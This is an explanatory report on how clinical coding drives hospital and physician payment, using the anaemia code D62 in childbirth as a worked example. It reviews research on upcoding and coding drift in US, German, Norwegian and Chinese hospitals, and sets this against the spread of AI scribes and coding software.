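# AI-assisted clinical coding: how payment shapes the codes and how the codes shape later models

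## From a patient's note to a code, a payment and a data record

Clinical coding means turning what clinicians write about a patient into standard category codes. An obstetrician may write that a woman bled heavily during delivery, that her haemoglobin fell sharply and that she now has acute blood-loss anaemia. A coder turns the last of these statements into D62, the code for acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia. Codes make it possible to sort, count and compare millions of records. In the United States and many other countries, fixed formulas also use the codes on a record to calculate how much a hospital, a doctor or an insurer receives.

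Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, sometimes with suggested codes. Computer-assisted coding software proposes codes for a person to approve, while autonomous coding software sends codes to billing without a person reviewing each one. How these tools affect bills depends on documents, coding rules and payment formulas that are much older than the tools.

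### Who assigns the codes, and from what

The main list of diagnosis codes is the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization maintains. Most countries use its tenth revision, ICD-10, and the United States has a far more detailed version, ICD-10-CM, with more than 70,000 codes. American hospitals record inpatient procedures with codes from a separate list, ICD-10-PCS, and clinicians bill visits and services with Current Procedural Terminology, which the American Medical Association owns. The lists change every year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, added 103 inpatient procedure codes for the year that began on October 1, 2026. Medicare is the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people.

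In an office or clinic, the clinician usually picks the codes, often from a menu in the electronic record while finishing the note. After a hospital stay, a professional coder reads the admission history, progress notes, operation reports and discharge summary, and assigns codes for the whole stay. Many hospitals also employ documentation specialists, often nurses by training, who read the record while the patient is still on the ward. If a note is vague or omits a condition that the test results suggest, the specialist sends the clinician a written query. The specialist cannot add a diagnosis, but a query can lead the clinician to write the words the coder needs.

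CMS, the National Center for Health Statistics and two professional associations jointly write the official guidelines that US coders follow. Under these guidelines, a coder may not infer a diagnosis from a laboratory value, so a coder cannot code anaemia from a very low haemoglobin alone. Once a clinician has written that a condition exists, the coder may code it without checking which criteria the clinician applied.

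Childbirth has its own coding rules. ICD10monitor's *OB Coding* explains that an uneventful full-term birth takes the code O80 as its principal diagnosis, the main reason for the stay. If a complication occurs, the coder must usually make that the principal diagnosis, even if it arose after admission. Anaemia also needs a companion code from the pregnancy chapter, O99.02.

### Hospital stays: a base rate times a weight

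A claim is the bill, with its codes, that a provider sends to an insurer. For most hospital stays, Medicare pays one price per claim, fixed in advance under its inpatient prospective payment system (IPPS). The price depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a class of clinically similar stays that cost roughly the same on average. Medicare had 772 of these groups in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, and has 768 in fiscal 2027, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*.

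1. The coder enters a principal diagnosis, the secondary diagnoses and the procedures.
2. Grouper software assigns the stay to a single DRG from those codes and from the patient's age, sex and discharge status.
3. Each DRG has a weight, which expresses the average cost of its stays relative to the national average for all stays. A DRG with a weight of 2 costs about twice the average.
4. Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate in dollars.

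The federal workers' compensation programme uses the same method, multiplying the DRG weight by factors specific to each hospital, under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *How are payments for inpatient medical services determined?*

The national base rate has an operating part and a smaller capital part, which covers buildings and equipment. The Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* lists $6,752.61 and $524.15 for fiscal 2026, a total of $7,276.76. For fiscal 2027 the two parts are $6,848.98 and $540.03. Each year CMS raises the operating part by forecast hospital cost inflation less an allowance for productivity. For fiscal 2027 that was 3.2 percent less 0.9 points, and further adjustments reduced the net rise to 1.43 percent, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

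No hospital receives exactly the national rate. CMS multiplies the labour share of the operating part, 66 percent where wages are above average and 62 percent elsewhere, by an index of local wages. At a wage index of 1.2, the fiscal 2027 operating rate rises from about $6,849 to about $7,754. Teaching hospitals and hospitals that treat many poor patients receive additional payments. If the cost of a case exceeds the normal payment by more than $49,346, Medicare pays 80 percent of the cost above that threshold. These adjustments vary from hospital to hospital, while the codes affect the payment through the weight.

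Many DRGs have severity tiers, and secondary diagnoses determine the tier. CMS classes some diagnosis codes as a complication or comorbidity (CC) and more serious ones as a major complication or comorbidity (MCC). CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) lists these codes and their exceptions. Some CCs do not count alongside certain principal diagnoses, and some codes count as MCCs only if the patient is discharged alive. One qualifying code is enough to set the tier, so a claim with six CCs is in the same tier as a claim with one. An extra code therefore changes the payment only when it is the first at its level.

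The value of a tier varies widely by diagnosis. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services republishes Medicare's fiscal 2026 weights for use in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. At the national base rate, those weights make a stay for renal failure worth about $2,005 more with a CC than without one, and a further $4,404 with an MCC. For kidney and urinary tract infections, a CC adds nothing and an MCC adds about $2,553. For sepsis without prolonged mechanical ventilation, an MCC adds about $6,689. Coagulation disorders have one price regardless of the patient's other conditions.

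### The same birth with and without D62

Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* (2025), a claim for a vaginal delivery with no sterilisation or D&C (dilation and curettage, a surgical clearing of the womb) during the stay qualifies for this family of DRGs if it has a code for the outcome, such as Z37.0 for a single live birth, and a code for the delivery itself. The secondary diagnoses then determine which of three DRGs applies. D62 counts as a CC when it is a secondary diagnosis, according to *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a code reference from the coding-software vendor RapidClaims.

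| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | DRG | Weight, fiscal 2026 | Payment at the national base rate | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CC or MCC | 807 | 0.6742 | $4,906 | 2.2 days |
| D62 (a CC) and no MCC | 806 | 0.7540 | $5,487 | 2.7 days |
| Any MCC | 805 | 1.0792 | $7,853 | 4.5 days |

This one code adds 0.0798 to the weight and $581, about 12 percent, to the price. CMS has since recalculated the weights for fiscal 2027, and its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) also lists a correction notice dated September 29, 2026. With the new base rate and the old weights, the difference would be $590.

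DRG 806 pays more because women in it stay half a day longer on average, and some need iron infusions or blood. If a hospital treats the anaemia but omits the code, it is underpaid by $581. It is overpaid by the same amount if it codes D62 for a woman who lost an ordinary amount of blood. The sum is small compared with the sepsis figure, but births are common. At a hospital with 3,000 such deliveries a year, moving 5% of them from DRG 807 to DRG 806 would bring in about $87,000.

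Those dollar amounts are closer to a price list than a typical bill, because Medicare covers few births. Medicaid programmes and private insurers pay for most of them, and they do not all use Medicare's scheme. Kentucky's Medicaid programme bases its payments on the Medicare weights. The Mississippi Division of Medicaid (2026) uses another classification, Solventum's All Patient Refined DRGs, and rescales the weights so that the average across its own patients is 1.0. How much D62 adds to the payment for a birth therefore depends on the payer. This report later uses D62 as the main test case for what happened to bills once AI tools arrived.

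### Outpatient visits: five levels of complexity

A DRG payment covers the hospital but not the doctors, who bill separately for their work on the ward and in their offices. Their claims for most consultations carry an evaluation and management (E/M) code, whose level, usually 1 to 5, grades the complexity of the visit. In an office, the clinician may choose the level by the total time spent on the patient that day or by the complexity of the medical decisions, but in an emergency department the level depends only on the complexity of the decisions.

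The American Medical Association's guidelines grade a visit's complexity on the problems the clinician addressed, the data they reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a level when at least two of the three reach it. Suppose a doctor sees a patient for one stable chronic illness and renews a prescription. The prescription counts as moderate risk, but a single stable illness is a low-complexity problem, so the visit is coded at level 3. If the doctor also addressed a second stable chronic illness, and the note records it, the visit reaches level 4. A scribe can change whether the note mentions that second illness.

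Medicare then takes the code's relative value units, which stand for the clinician's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. It adjusts each for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a conversion factor in dollars. The level of an office visit sets its price, and the diagnosis codes on the claim serve mainly to justify the service.

Upcoding is coding a patient or a service as more severe or complex than the facts support, and undercoding is the reverse. Neither term implies intent, since a careless coder and a dishonest one can submit the same claim. Some insurers respond to high-level codes by downcoding, which means replacing the billed code with a cheaper one, so they pay the level 4 fee for a visit billed at level 5.

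### Payment per insured person: the risk score

About half of people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a monthly payment for each member and pay for that member's care. If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by avoiding sick people. CMS therefore scales each payment by a risk score, which it calculates from the member's age, sex and diagnosis codes.

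Many diagnosis codes don't affect the score. Those that do are grouped into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), which are sets of related diagnoses with similar expected costs. They are hierarchical because only the most severe category in a family of conditions counts, so a patient with both complicated and uncomplicated forms of a disease gets one addition to the score. CMS adds a factor for age and sex to the factors for the remaining HCCs, makes some across-the-board corrections, and multiplies the insurer's base rate by the result. In a made-up example, a base rate of $1,000 a month and a demographic factor of 0.5 give a monthly payment of $500. One HCC worth 0.2 raises the payment to $700, or $2,400 more over a year.

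Unlike with a hospital bill, diagnoses from one calendar year set the payment for the next. A chronic condition that nobody records in a given year drops out of the score even though the patient still has it. The extra money goes to the insurer, which may or may not share it with the doctor who wrote the note.

A related model covers the private plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act. In that model, childbirth can affect the risk score directly. *Other immediate postpartum hemorrhage* (2026), an entry in the lookup service HCC Buddy, lists the bleeding code O72.1 under HCC 208, with a value that varies by the plan's level of cover. According to the same entry, the note must show that the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition, so a bare mention is not enough. O72.1 records the bleeding and D62 records the anaemia that may follow, and a woman can have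 either without the other.

### How other countries compare

Most rich countries pay hospitals at least partly through case groups of this kind. England's are called Healthcare Resource Groups. Coders in National Health Service hospitals use ICD-10 for diagnoses and a British list, OPCS-4, for procedures, and grouper software assigns the stay to a group with a price. Many of the groups split by severity, as DRGs do, but the English method adds up points across the secondary diagnoses, while Medicare uses the single most serious one. Much English hospital income now comes as fixed sums, so payment depends less on the codes. General practitioners in England do not bill by visit level. Australia and Germany have their own DRG systems, and Germany also adjusts payments to its statutory health insurers according to the diagnoses that doctors record for their members. Other countries therefore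 have incentives like those in the American system, but they are weaker or arise at different points in the payment system.

### What the note supports and what the patient has

An auditor can ask whether the note supports a D62 on a claim, and whether the woman really had acute blood-loss anaemia by accepted medical criteria, which is a question of clinical validity. The note may support the code even though she did not meet the criteria, or fail to support it even though she did.

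*Postoperative Anemia Secondary to Expected Blood Loss* (2004), published in the American Hospital Association's advisory bulletin for coders, *AHA Coding Clinic*, includes a reader's complaint about surgeons who would not document anaemia after operations. The patients' blood values had dropped to levels suggestive of anaemia, and the surgeons monitored and even transfused some of them, yet regarded the blood loss as an expected part of the operation. Such patients may well have anaemia, but the coder cannot code it if the surgeon has not documented it.

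In the opposite case, a clinician writes "acute blood-loss anaemia" in the note of a woman whose haemoglobin dipped slightly, as it does after most births. The coder may assign D62, and a reviewer who checks only the wording will pass it, but a physician reviewer might not. *Anemia (Blood Loss) and Polycythemia*, from the training company CCO, describes the condition as sudden, significant blood loss with an acute drop in haemoglobin. ICD-10-CM sets no numerical threshold for the drop, so competent clinicians will disagree about cases in the middle range, and no audit can resolve that disagreement.

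ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, says in *Boosting consistency when reporting postpartum hemorrhage* that coders should not report routine or expected bleeding at delivery unless the clinician documents it as excessive or as a complication. It also advises hospitals to check whether their coding pathways take coders straight to postpartum haemorrhage whenever a note mentions bleeding or a poorly contracting womb. Ordinary software can cause this error without AI. An AI scribe adds to the problem because a phrase that it inserts and a busy clinician leaves in place supports a code just as well as one the clinician chose.

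### Four reasons why a code becomes more common

Suppose the share of a hospital's births coded with D62 rises from 8 to 12 percent in two years. At least four different sequences of events would produce the same increase.

1. Sicker patients. More women bleed heavily, perhaps because the hospital has begun to accept high-risk referrals. Transfusions and low haemoglobin results should rise along with the code.
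2. Fuller documentation. Women bleed as much as before, but clinicians now write it down. ACDIS recommends templates with a mandatory field for estimated blood loss, and a hospital that adopted them could see its rate go up with no change in anyone's health. The old rate was then too low.
3. A changed rule. A professional body redefines haemorrhage, an official bulletin alters its advice, or CMS moves a code on or off the CC list. Such changes tend to produce a step at a known date and across many hospitals at once.
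4. An unsupported code. Coders, clinicians or software assign D62 where the chart does not bear it out. To find this, somebody has to read charts.

Coding intensity is how sick patients of a given true health appear in the record, whether or not the codes are justified. Fuller documentation and unsupported codes both raise it. Coding drift is a change over time in how the same clinical facts are coded, and it includes everything on the list except sicker patients.

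It is rarely possible to tell the four explanations apart from claims data alone, and more than one can apply in the same month. A scribe might capture real anaemia that obstetricians used to leave out and, on the next chart, record anaemia in a woman who never had it. Hospitals and vendors tend to attribute a rising code to fuller documentation, while insurers tend to attribute it to unsupported codes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, so independent laboratory results and chart reviews would help.

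### Who uses the codes after the bill

Codes are usually used again after the hospital is paid. CMS computes the DRG weights from past claims and hospital cost reports, so codes from one year help to set the prices of a later one. For fiscal 2027 it used claims from fiscal 2025, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. Codes also determine which patients count in Medicare's quality programmes. According to HFMA, CMS will include sepsis from fiscal 2030 in the scheme that cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. Whether a patient with an infection is counted will then depend partly on whether the claim has a sepsis code.

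Hospitals publish statistics from the same data. Ballad Health (2026), a hospital system in Tennessee and Virginia, reports deaths, readmissions and costs by DRG. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with an MCC, it reports 0.82 percent mortality and 18.19 percent readmission. For heart attack with an MCC, it reports 0.00 percent mortality because that DRG covers only patients discharged alive. Changes in coding can also make these averages misleading. If coders start to place mildly ill patients in the MCC tier, average mortality can fall in both tiers even if no patient fares better, because the patients who move are sicker than those they leave and healthier than those they join.

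Epidemiologists use coded records to estimate how common a disease is, and health economists use them to adjust for how sick a hospital's patients were. Developers of machine-learning models use codes as labels, the recorded answers they train a model on or score it against. A model trained with D62 as its label learns to predict which women received the code. This is close to predicting which women had the anaemia, but how close depends on the factors described above.

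### How widely the tools are in use

In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a short technology briefing, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians who use AI to help with documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The figure combines note-taking with coding and counts clinicians, so it does not measure AI use in hospital coding departments. GAO is less exact about those departments. It says tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are "already in widespread use", and newer ones may assign codes autonomously.

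Scribes and coding software are attractive because they may save time and money. American clinicians work 57 hours a week on average, seven of them on administration, and in one study that GAO cites, scribes cut documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes per appointment. One developer reported that its own coding software was more than 95 percent accurate at a health system with five hospitals and saved the emergency departments over $1 million a year in coding costs. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy, and it warned that the tools could raise health spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than clinicians did without them. It also noted that some scribes may not keep the recording or the transcript. Without those, an outsider can compare the code with the note but not the note with what the patient and the doctor said.

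## How payment changed hospital coding before AI

In 1981 the physician Donald Simborg described "DRG creep", in which a hospital deliberately changes the mix of patients it reports to raise its income. Two years later Medicare began to pay hospitals by DRG, and the average weight of Medicare cases rose. The rise alone is weak evidence of creep, since sicker patients, fuller notes or a changed rule could also have caused it. Economists have therefore looked for patterns in the codes that track payment and that illness alone would be unlikely to produce.

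### The price change of 1988

Medicare sorted many conditions into pairs of DRGs. Until fiscal 1988, a patient went into the better-paid DRG if the claim carried a complication or comorbidity, or if the patient was at least 70 years old. Medicare then dropped the age test and recalculated the weights. The price gap between the two DRGs widened a lot in some pairs and little in others, for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients were.

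In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) used this reform, which produced large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions, as a natural experiment. Dafny found that hospitals moved patients towards the codes whose prices had risen most, and that for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. Sicker elderly patients would not explain this pattern, because they should have raised the share with complications in all the pairs, or at least without regard to price.

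She also found that hospitals did not admit noticeably more patients with the diagnoses that now paid more, and did not give those patients more intensive or better care. So the hospitals mainly changed what they recorded.

A price change like this is probably the best tool available for linking codes to money, because the researcher knows when it happened and can compare diagnoses it affected with diagnoses it barely touched. But the comparison measures only the response to the change, so it misses any upcoding that already existed. It also can't show that the additional codes were false. Before 1988 a coder had no financial reason to record a 75-year-old's complication, since age already put the patient in the better-paid DRG. The reform created a reason, which was strongest where the payment gap was widest. Some of the complications that appeared afterwards must have been real ones that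 coders used to leave out.

### Pneumonia and the owners of hospitals

Doctors often find it difficult to tell ordinary pneumonia from the more serious lung infections that Medicare puts in a separate DRG, "respiratory infections". In the 1990s Medicare paid hospitals about $2,000 more for a patient in that DRG. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, calculated the share of patients across both categories who were placed in the most expensive DRG. A bad winter for pneumonia raises the total number of patients but has no obvious effect on this share.

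Between 1989 and 1996 the share rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 in those that remained for-profit, and 37 in those that converted to for-profit status. It then fell significantly after federal lawsuits against hospital chains and bad publicity. Pneumonia might have become more severe everywhere, but that would hardly explain why the share rose most in converted hospitals or why it fell after the lawsuits.

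Comparing hospitals by owner has its own weaknesses. It can't detect upcoding that every hospital does to the same degree, and Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in markets dominated by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their competitors. For-profit hospitals may also attract different patients. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016), a study of Norwegian hospitals, reports that the results in the published version of Silverman and Skinner's paper, *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (2004), hold up under different statistical models but change with the DRGs included.

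Researchers can use differences in enforcement, like differences in ownership, to study hospital billing. *Detecting Medicare Abuse* (Becker, Kessler and McClellan, 2004) uses a 20 percent random sample of elderly Medicare patients who went to hospital between 1994 and 1998 with one or more of six illnesses prone to abusive billing. It compares anti-fraud effort across states and years to identify the kinds of patients and hospitals whose bills responded to it. It also links the claims to death records to test whether patients fared worse where enforcement was stricter. This method detects only billing that hospitals will change under legal pressure, so it misses any billing they believe they can defend.

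### Birth weights just under a payment threshold

Germany provides the clearest evidence because one of its payment rules depends on a number, birth weight. Until 2003, German hospitals received a daily rate for newborn care. Since then, payment has depended largely on birth weight, with steps at 600, 750, 875, 1,000, 1,250, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 grams. The table shows part of the 2010 price list for infants who survived and needed no surgery, as Jürges and Köberlein (2015) reconstructed it in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*

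| Recorded birth weight | Average payment | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,249 g | €34,075 | 45.2 days |
| 1,250–1,499 g | €27,205 | 36.6 days |
| 1,500–1,999 g | €13,848 | 12.3 days |
| 2,000–2,499 g | €4,080 | 5.1 days |
| 2,500 g or more | €1,108 | 3.5 days |

The prices are reasonable as averages, since they fall roughly in line with the length of stay, but not near the boundary between weight classes. The hospital is paid over €13,000 more for an infant of 1,490 grams than for one of 1,510 grams, though both need about the same care.

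True birth weights have a smooth distribution, and no biological process would produce a shortage of infants just above 1,500 grams and a surplus just below it. Jürges and Köberlein counted births in narrow weight brackets, using official records of about 10 million German births from 1996 to 2010, including about 748,000 under 2,500 grams. They corrected for rounding, because midwives tend to record weights in multiples of 50 and 100 grams. After 2003, recorded weights clustered just below the thresholds that affected payment, but not at other weights. Bunching analysis uses the size of these clusters to estimate how many infants had been recorded below a threshold when they weighed more.

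Hospitals shifted an estimated 12,000 infants at least, around 3 percent of all low-weight births, across payment thresholds over eight years. They received nearly €115 million in excess payment, or a little under €10,000 per infant. The shifting was more common at thresholds with a larger difference in price, and in hospitals that treated the infant themselves and so received the payment.

Auditors can do almost nothing about a single false birth weight, because normal weight loss can hide the error. Newborns lose about 10 percent of their weight in the first few days, which is about 150 grams for an infant of 1,510 grams, and the false entry need only be off by 20 grams. The record would look odd only if later weighings showed a sudden jump.

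Doctors and midwives tended not to falsify the weights of infants with a poor chance of survival. Revenue explains this well enough, because a hospital got a flat €3,037 for an infant who died within the first days, whatever its weight. But they were also more likely to falsify the weights of infants born early for their weight, who usually need longer care. Revenue alone does not explain this, because the treatment costs the same whichever weight is recorded. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff find it easier to cheat if the false weight brings the payment closer to the cost they expect.

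The extra money does not seem to have paid for extra care. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann used data on all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 to compare newborns recorded below the thresholds with those above, and found no difference in the quantity or quality of care that the threshold could explain.

Bunching analysis needs a sharp cut-off and a fine-grained measurement, and most of clinical coding has neither. For example, claims show whether D62, the code for acute blood-loss anemia, was assigned, but not how much blood the patient lost. Even for birth weight, the analysis can only estimate how many infants had their recorded weights shifted, not identify which ones. That estimate can also be too high, because there was already a small surplus of births just under 1,000 and 1,500 grams before the payment reform, which an analyst could mistake for a response to the new prices.

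Some payment thresholds give hospitals a reason to change the treatment as well as the record. In the German system, payment also jumps when an infant has spent more than 120 hours on a ventilator. For an infant of 1,500 to 1,999 grams with significant complications, the 121st hour can add about €20,000 to the payment. Jürges and Köberlein could not test with their data whether hospitals prolong ventilation to pass this threshold. They point out that doing so would be worse than recording a false weight, because longer ventilation raises the risk of serious infection.

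### Severity that rises while care stays the same

Medicare replaced its paired DRGs with the current severity tiers in fiscal 2008. Since then, American research has relied mostly on a looser test than those above. Sicker patients generally stay longer, need more treatment and die more often. If hospitals report more patients in the top tier but length of stay, treatment and death rates don't change, a change in coding is a likelier explanation than sicker patients.

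The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level increased by almost 20 percent from fiscal 2014 to 2019, while the average length of those stays fell. More than half of them had just one diagnosis that qualified them for that level. The inspector general concluded that such stays were vulnerable to improper billing. The rules require only one major complication or comorbidity (MCC), so a claim with a single MCC may be correct. But it is easier to overturn than a claim with several, because the severity level depends on one diagnosis being valid.

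In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an issue brief for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) cite a *JAMA Network Open* cohort study with a similar finding. From 2012 to 2016, growth in DRGs with major complications was accompanied by higher payments but no corresponding increase in how ill patients were. Insurers have an interest in this finding, but the inspector general, who does not pay claims, found much the same trend.

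The largest dollar figure comes from *Upcoding Linked to up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It used discharge records for patients of all insurers in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin, which account for about a fifth of American hospital discharges (Axios, *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds*, 2024). The study covered stays for 239 conditions (RAND, *Two-Thirds of the Growth in High Intensity Hospital Stays Not Explained*, 2024).

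The calculation goes as follows.

1. Discharges at the top severity level rose from 17.2 per 1,000 people in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, an increase of 41 percent.
2. A statistical model predicted how many there would have been in 2019 if hospitals had gone on coding as they did in 2011, given the changes in patients, length of stay and hospitals. The prediction was a rise of 13 percent, to about 19.4.
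3. The difference, 28 of the 41 points, is the part that the model attributes to coding.
4. Priced at what insurers paid for those stays, it came to $14.6 billion in 2019. Private health plans paid $5.8 billion of this, Medicare $4.6 billion and Medicaid $1.8 billion.

The result depends mostly on the third step. The model does not include patients' laboratory results or charts, so any real worsening of health that it fails to measure is counted in the coding share. Dinerstein (2024), in *Hospital Billing*, a physician's commentary on the study, stresses that the unexplained part is therefore an upper limit, as the words "up to" in the paper's title indicate. The United States also moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, in the middle of the period.

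The method could also err in the other direction and understate upcoding. If hospitals record more of a patient's chronic conditions than before, a model that adjusts for those conditions will attribute some of the coding change to worse health. A comparison with 2011 also misses any upcoding that already existed that year.

Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" for any move to a higher severity level, including moves that correctly describe how ill the patient is. The $14.6 billion is therefore an estimate of the cost of rising coding intensity, and only an unknown part of it is payment for conditions patients did not have.

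Length of stay is an unreliable measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals receive the same DRG payment however long a patient stays, so they have an incentive to discharge people sooner, and better surgical techniques make that possible. If stays are getting shorter for everyone, an unchanged average in the top tier could well mean that its patients are sicker. Mortality has the same problem when treatment improves. Treatments given directly for the diagnosis, such as transfusion for severe anaemia, are better evidence, but they miss patients whom doctors treat in other ways or only monitor.

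### Why the effect looked so small in Norway

Nearly all Norwegian hospitals belong to the state. Since 1997 they have received between 30 and 60 percent of their budgets through DRG payments and the rest as block grants. A hospital that earns more can spend the money on more treatment, save it or waste it, but has no shareholders to pay. This makes Norway a good place to test whether hospitals respond to price even without a profit motive.

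Anthun and colleagues studied 3,180,578 discharges from 26 hospitals between 1999 and 2008. They selected 76 pairs of diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) in which a secondary diagnosis moves the patient from an "uncomplicated" to a "complicated" group. They measured the price gap within each pair in DRG points, where one point is roughly the cost of an average patient, or about €3,600 in 2008, and scaled it by the share of the budget that depended on DRGs each year. To adjust for how ill patients were, they used an index of other illnesses that excluded the diagnoses that trigger the complicated group, since those were what they wanted to explain.

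The study's main innovation was to separate each pair's ten-year average price gap from its yearly departures from that average. A pair whose average gap was one point wider had 14.2 percentage points more of its patients in the complicated group (95 percent confidence interval 11.2 to 17.2). The typical gap was only 0.28 points, which corresponds to about four percentage points. When a given pair's gap widened by one point over time, its complicated share rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the interval, from −1.1 to 1.8, includes zero.

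If hospitals were coding to increase their payments, both numbers should be positive. The first could also be positive because conditions with costly complications may be ones in which complications are common, and Anthun and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. The second number is much closer to Dafny's test, and it is close to zero.

Part of the explanation is that the changes were small. For adult pneumonia, the second most common condition among the 76 pairs, the gap averaged 0.310 points and typically differed from that average by 0.037 points, or around €130 per patient. A hospital manager might not notice such a change, let alone retrain staff because of it. The American reform of 1988 made a much larger change all at once.

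The average also combines opposite results for medical and surgical DRGs. In medical pairs, where patients receive no operation, a one-point widening of the gap was associated with a rise of 5.1 percentage points in the complicated share. In surgical pairs, it was associated with a fall of 2.5 points. Patients who have had the same operation are more alike than patients who share a medical diagnosis, which leaves less room for judgement in their coding. That would explain a weak effect in surgical pairs but not a negative one, which upcoding also gives no reason to expect.

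The remaining explanation is that hospitals had already added most of the diagnoses they could justify. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (Anthun, 2021) extended the data to 2012. The share of complicated cases in paired DRGs rose from 27.9 percent in 1999 to 39.9 percent in 2002, peaked at 44.0 percent in 2006 and was 42.5 percent in 2012. So payment by DRG may have changed coding a lot in its first years and left few further diagnoses to add. A study of yearly responses to yearly prices would miss most of such an adjustment. It also could not show how much of the growth was overdue, more complete coding and how much was exaggeration, and Anthun and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

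Anthun's later study analyzed 5.5 million individual stays. Without controls, each additional DRG point in the price gap multiplied the odds that a patient was in the complicated group by 1.39, where 1 would mean no effect. This fell to 1.20 with controls for age and sex, and to 1.15 when he added length of stay, emergency admission and the type and cost of treatment. For 2008 to 2012, the figure dropped from 1.64 with no controls to 1.05 with all of them, including readmission and death within 30 days. The last result is a very small effect, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.06, though Anthun describes it as no effect. By comparison, a patient who died within 30 days had 4.7 times the odds of being in the complicated group.

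Controlling for length of stay may remove a little of the coding effect along with the effect of real illness, because longer stays produce more notes, and more notes give coders more secondary diagnoses to find. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Anthun also looked for indirect signs of upcoding. He reasoned that if hospitals move mild cases into the complicated group, its patients will on average be younger, die less often and be readmitted less often. Between 1999 and 2012, patients in paired DRGs became about three years younger relative to those in DRGs without a pair, and after 2008 their readmissions and deaths also fell relative to the others. Length of stay and recorded comorbidity moved the opposite way once he added controls. The comparison is flawed, however, because moving a patient between the two groups in a pair changes each group's average but not their combined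 average. The relative fall in age across all paired DRGs must therefore have some other cause, such as a change in who came to hospital.

Norway also has a settlement committee that audits hospitals' codes each year and takes back money for misuse, although the deductions usually amount to less than 0.1 percent of hospital budgets. It is unclear whether sums this small deter misuse.

The American and Norwegian results are less contradictory than they look, because hospitals seem to respond when payment by diagnosis is new or when a price changes a lot, and then settle at a higher level of recorded severity. Small yearly price changes have little effect after that. Profit strengthens the response, but the German midwives show that the response can occur without it.

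### What it took to do this by hand

To raise a hospital's coding intensity, someone had to read each patient's chart, and many hospitals never got very far with it. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, estimate that the 1988 rule change gave hospitals the chance to add five or more percentage points to their operating margins through upcoding alone. Hospitals with a lot of unused room to upcode were more likely to replace their management with a for-profit team. Evidently, some managers had left the opportunity unused for years.

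Manual coding is still laborious. For *Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, coders and administrators at five hospitals in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, where a national DRG scheme has been in place for some years. One interviewee said that the records department reviews and modifies codes at least three times before settlement. Another put the error rate of the hospital's physicians at 12 to 15 percent. Training courses on the rules sometimes also taught doctors how to get round them.

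In the interviews, some staff gave a reason for undercoding that the American studies do not mention. If a hospital's costs for a disease are consistently low, the authorities may cut the price for that disease the following year, so these staff said they deliberately put certain patients in a cheaper group to avoid making too much profit.

These changes took years. Top-severity discharges in the five American states grew by 41 percent over eight years, or a little over 4 percent a year, and the complicated share in Norway took seven years to peak. Changes this slow give payers a chance to notice and to adjust their prices or send auditors, although they apparently did not always manage it, given the $14.6 billion.

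Ethics also kept hospital staff from falsifying records in some cases. Jürges and Köberlein thought staff ethics were the only check on the birth weights recorded in German delivery rooms, where no audit could catch a false one.

Labour costs determined which codes were worth looking for. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a documentation specialist costs a hospital $60 an hour, spends half an hour on each chart and finds one missed CC in every 20 charts. Each missed CC then costs $600 to find. In renal failure, a CC adds about $2,005 to the Medicare price, more than three times the cost of finding it. For a vaginal birth, D62 adds $581, so the hospital loses money on the search. If reading a chart cost a tenth as much, each code would cost $60 to find, and searching birth charts would be profitable too.

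## How codes shift when the rules change

When a government redraws its payment groups or replaces its list of codes, the codes on hospital records can change within weeks even though the patients are much the same. This coding drift followed four American reforms: the start of payment by DRG in 1983, the introduction of severity tiers in fiscal 2008, the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, and new rules for office visits in 2021. A similar change has been under way in China since 2019. The estimates for the 2008 reform are the most detailed, because Medicare had to decide how much money to take back from hospitals.

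### Dividing a rise between illness and coding

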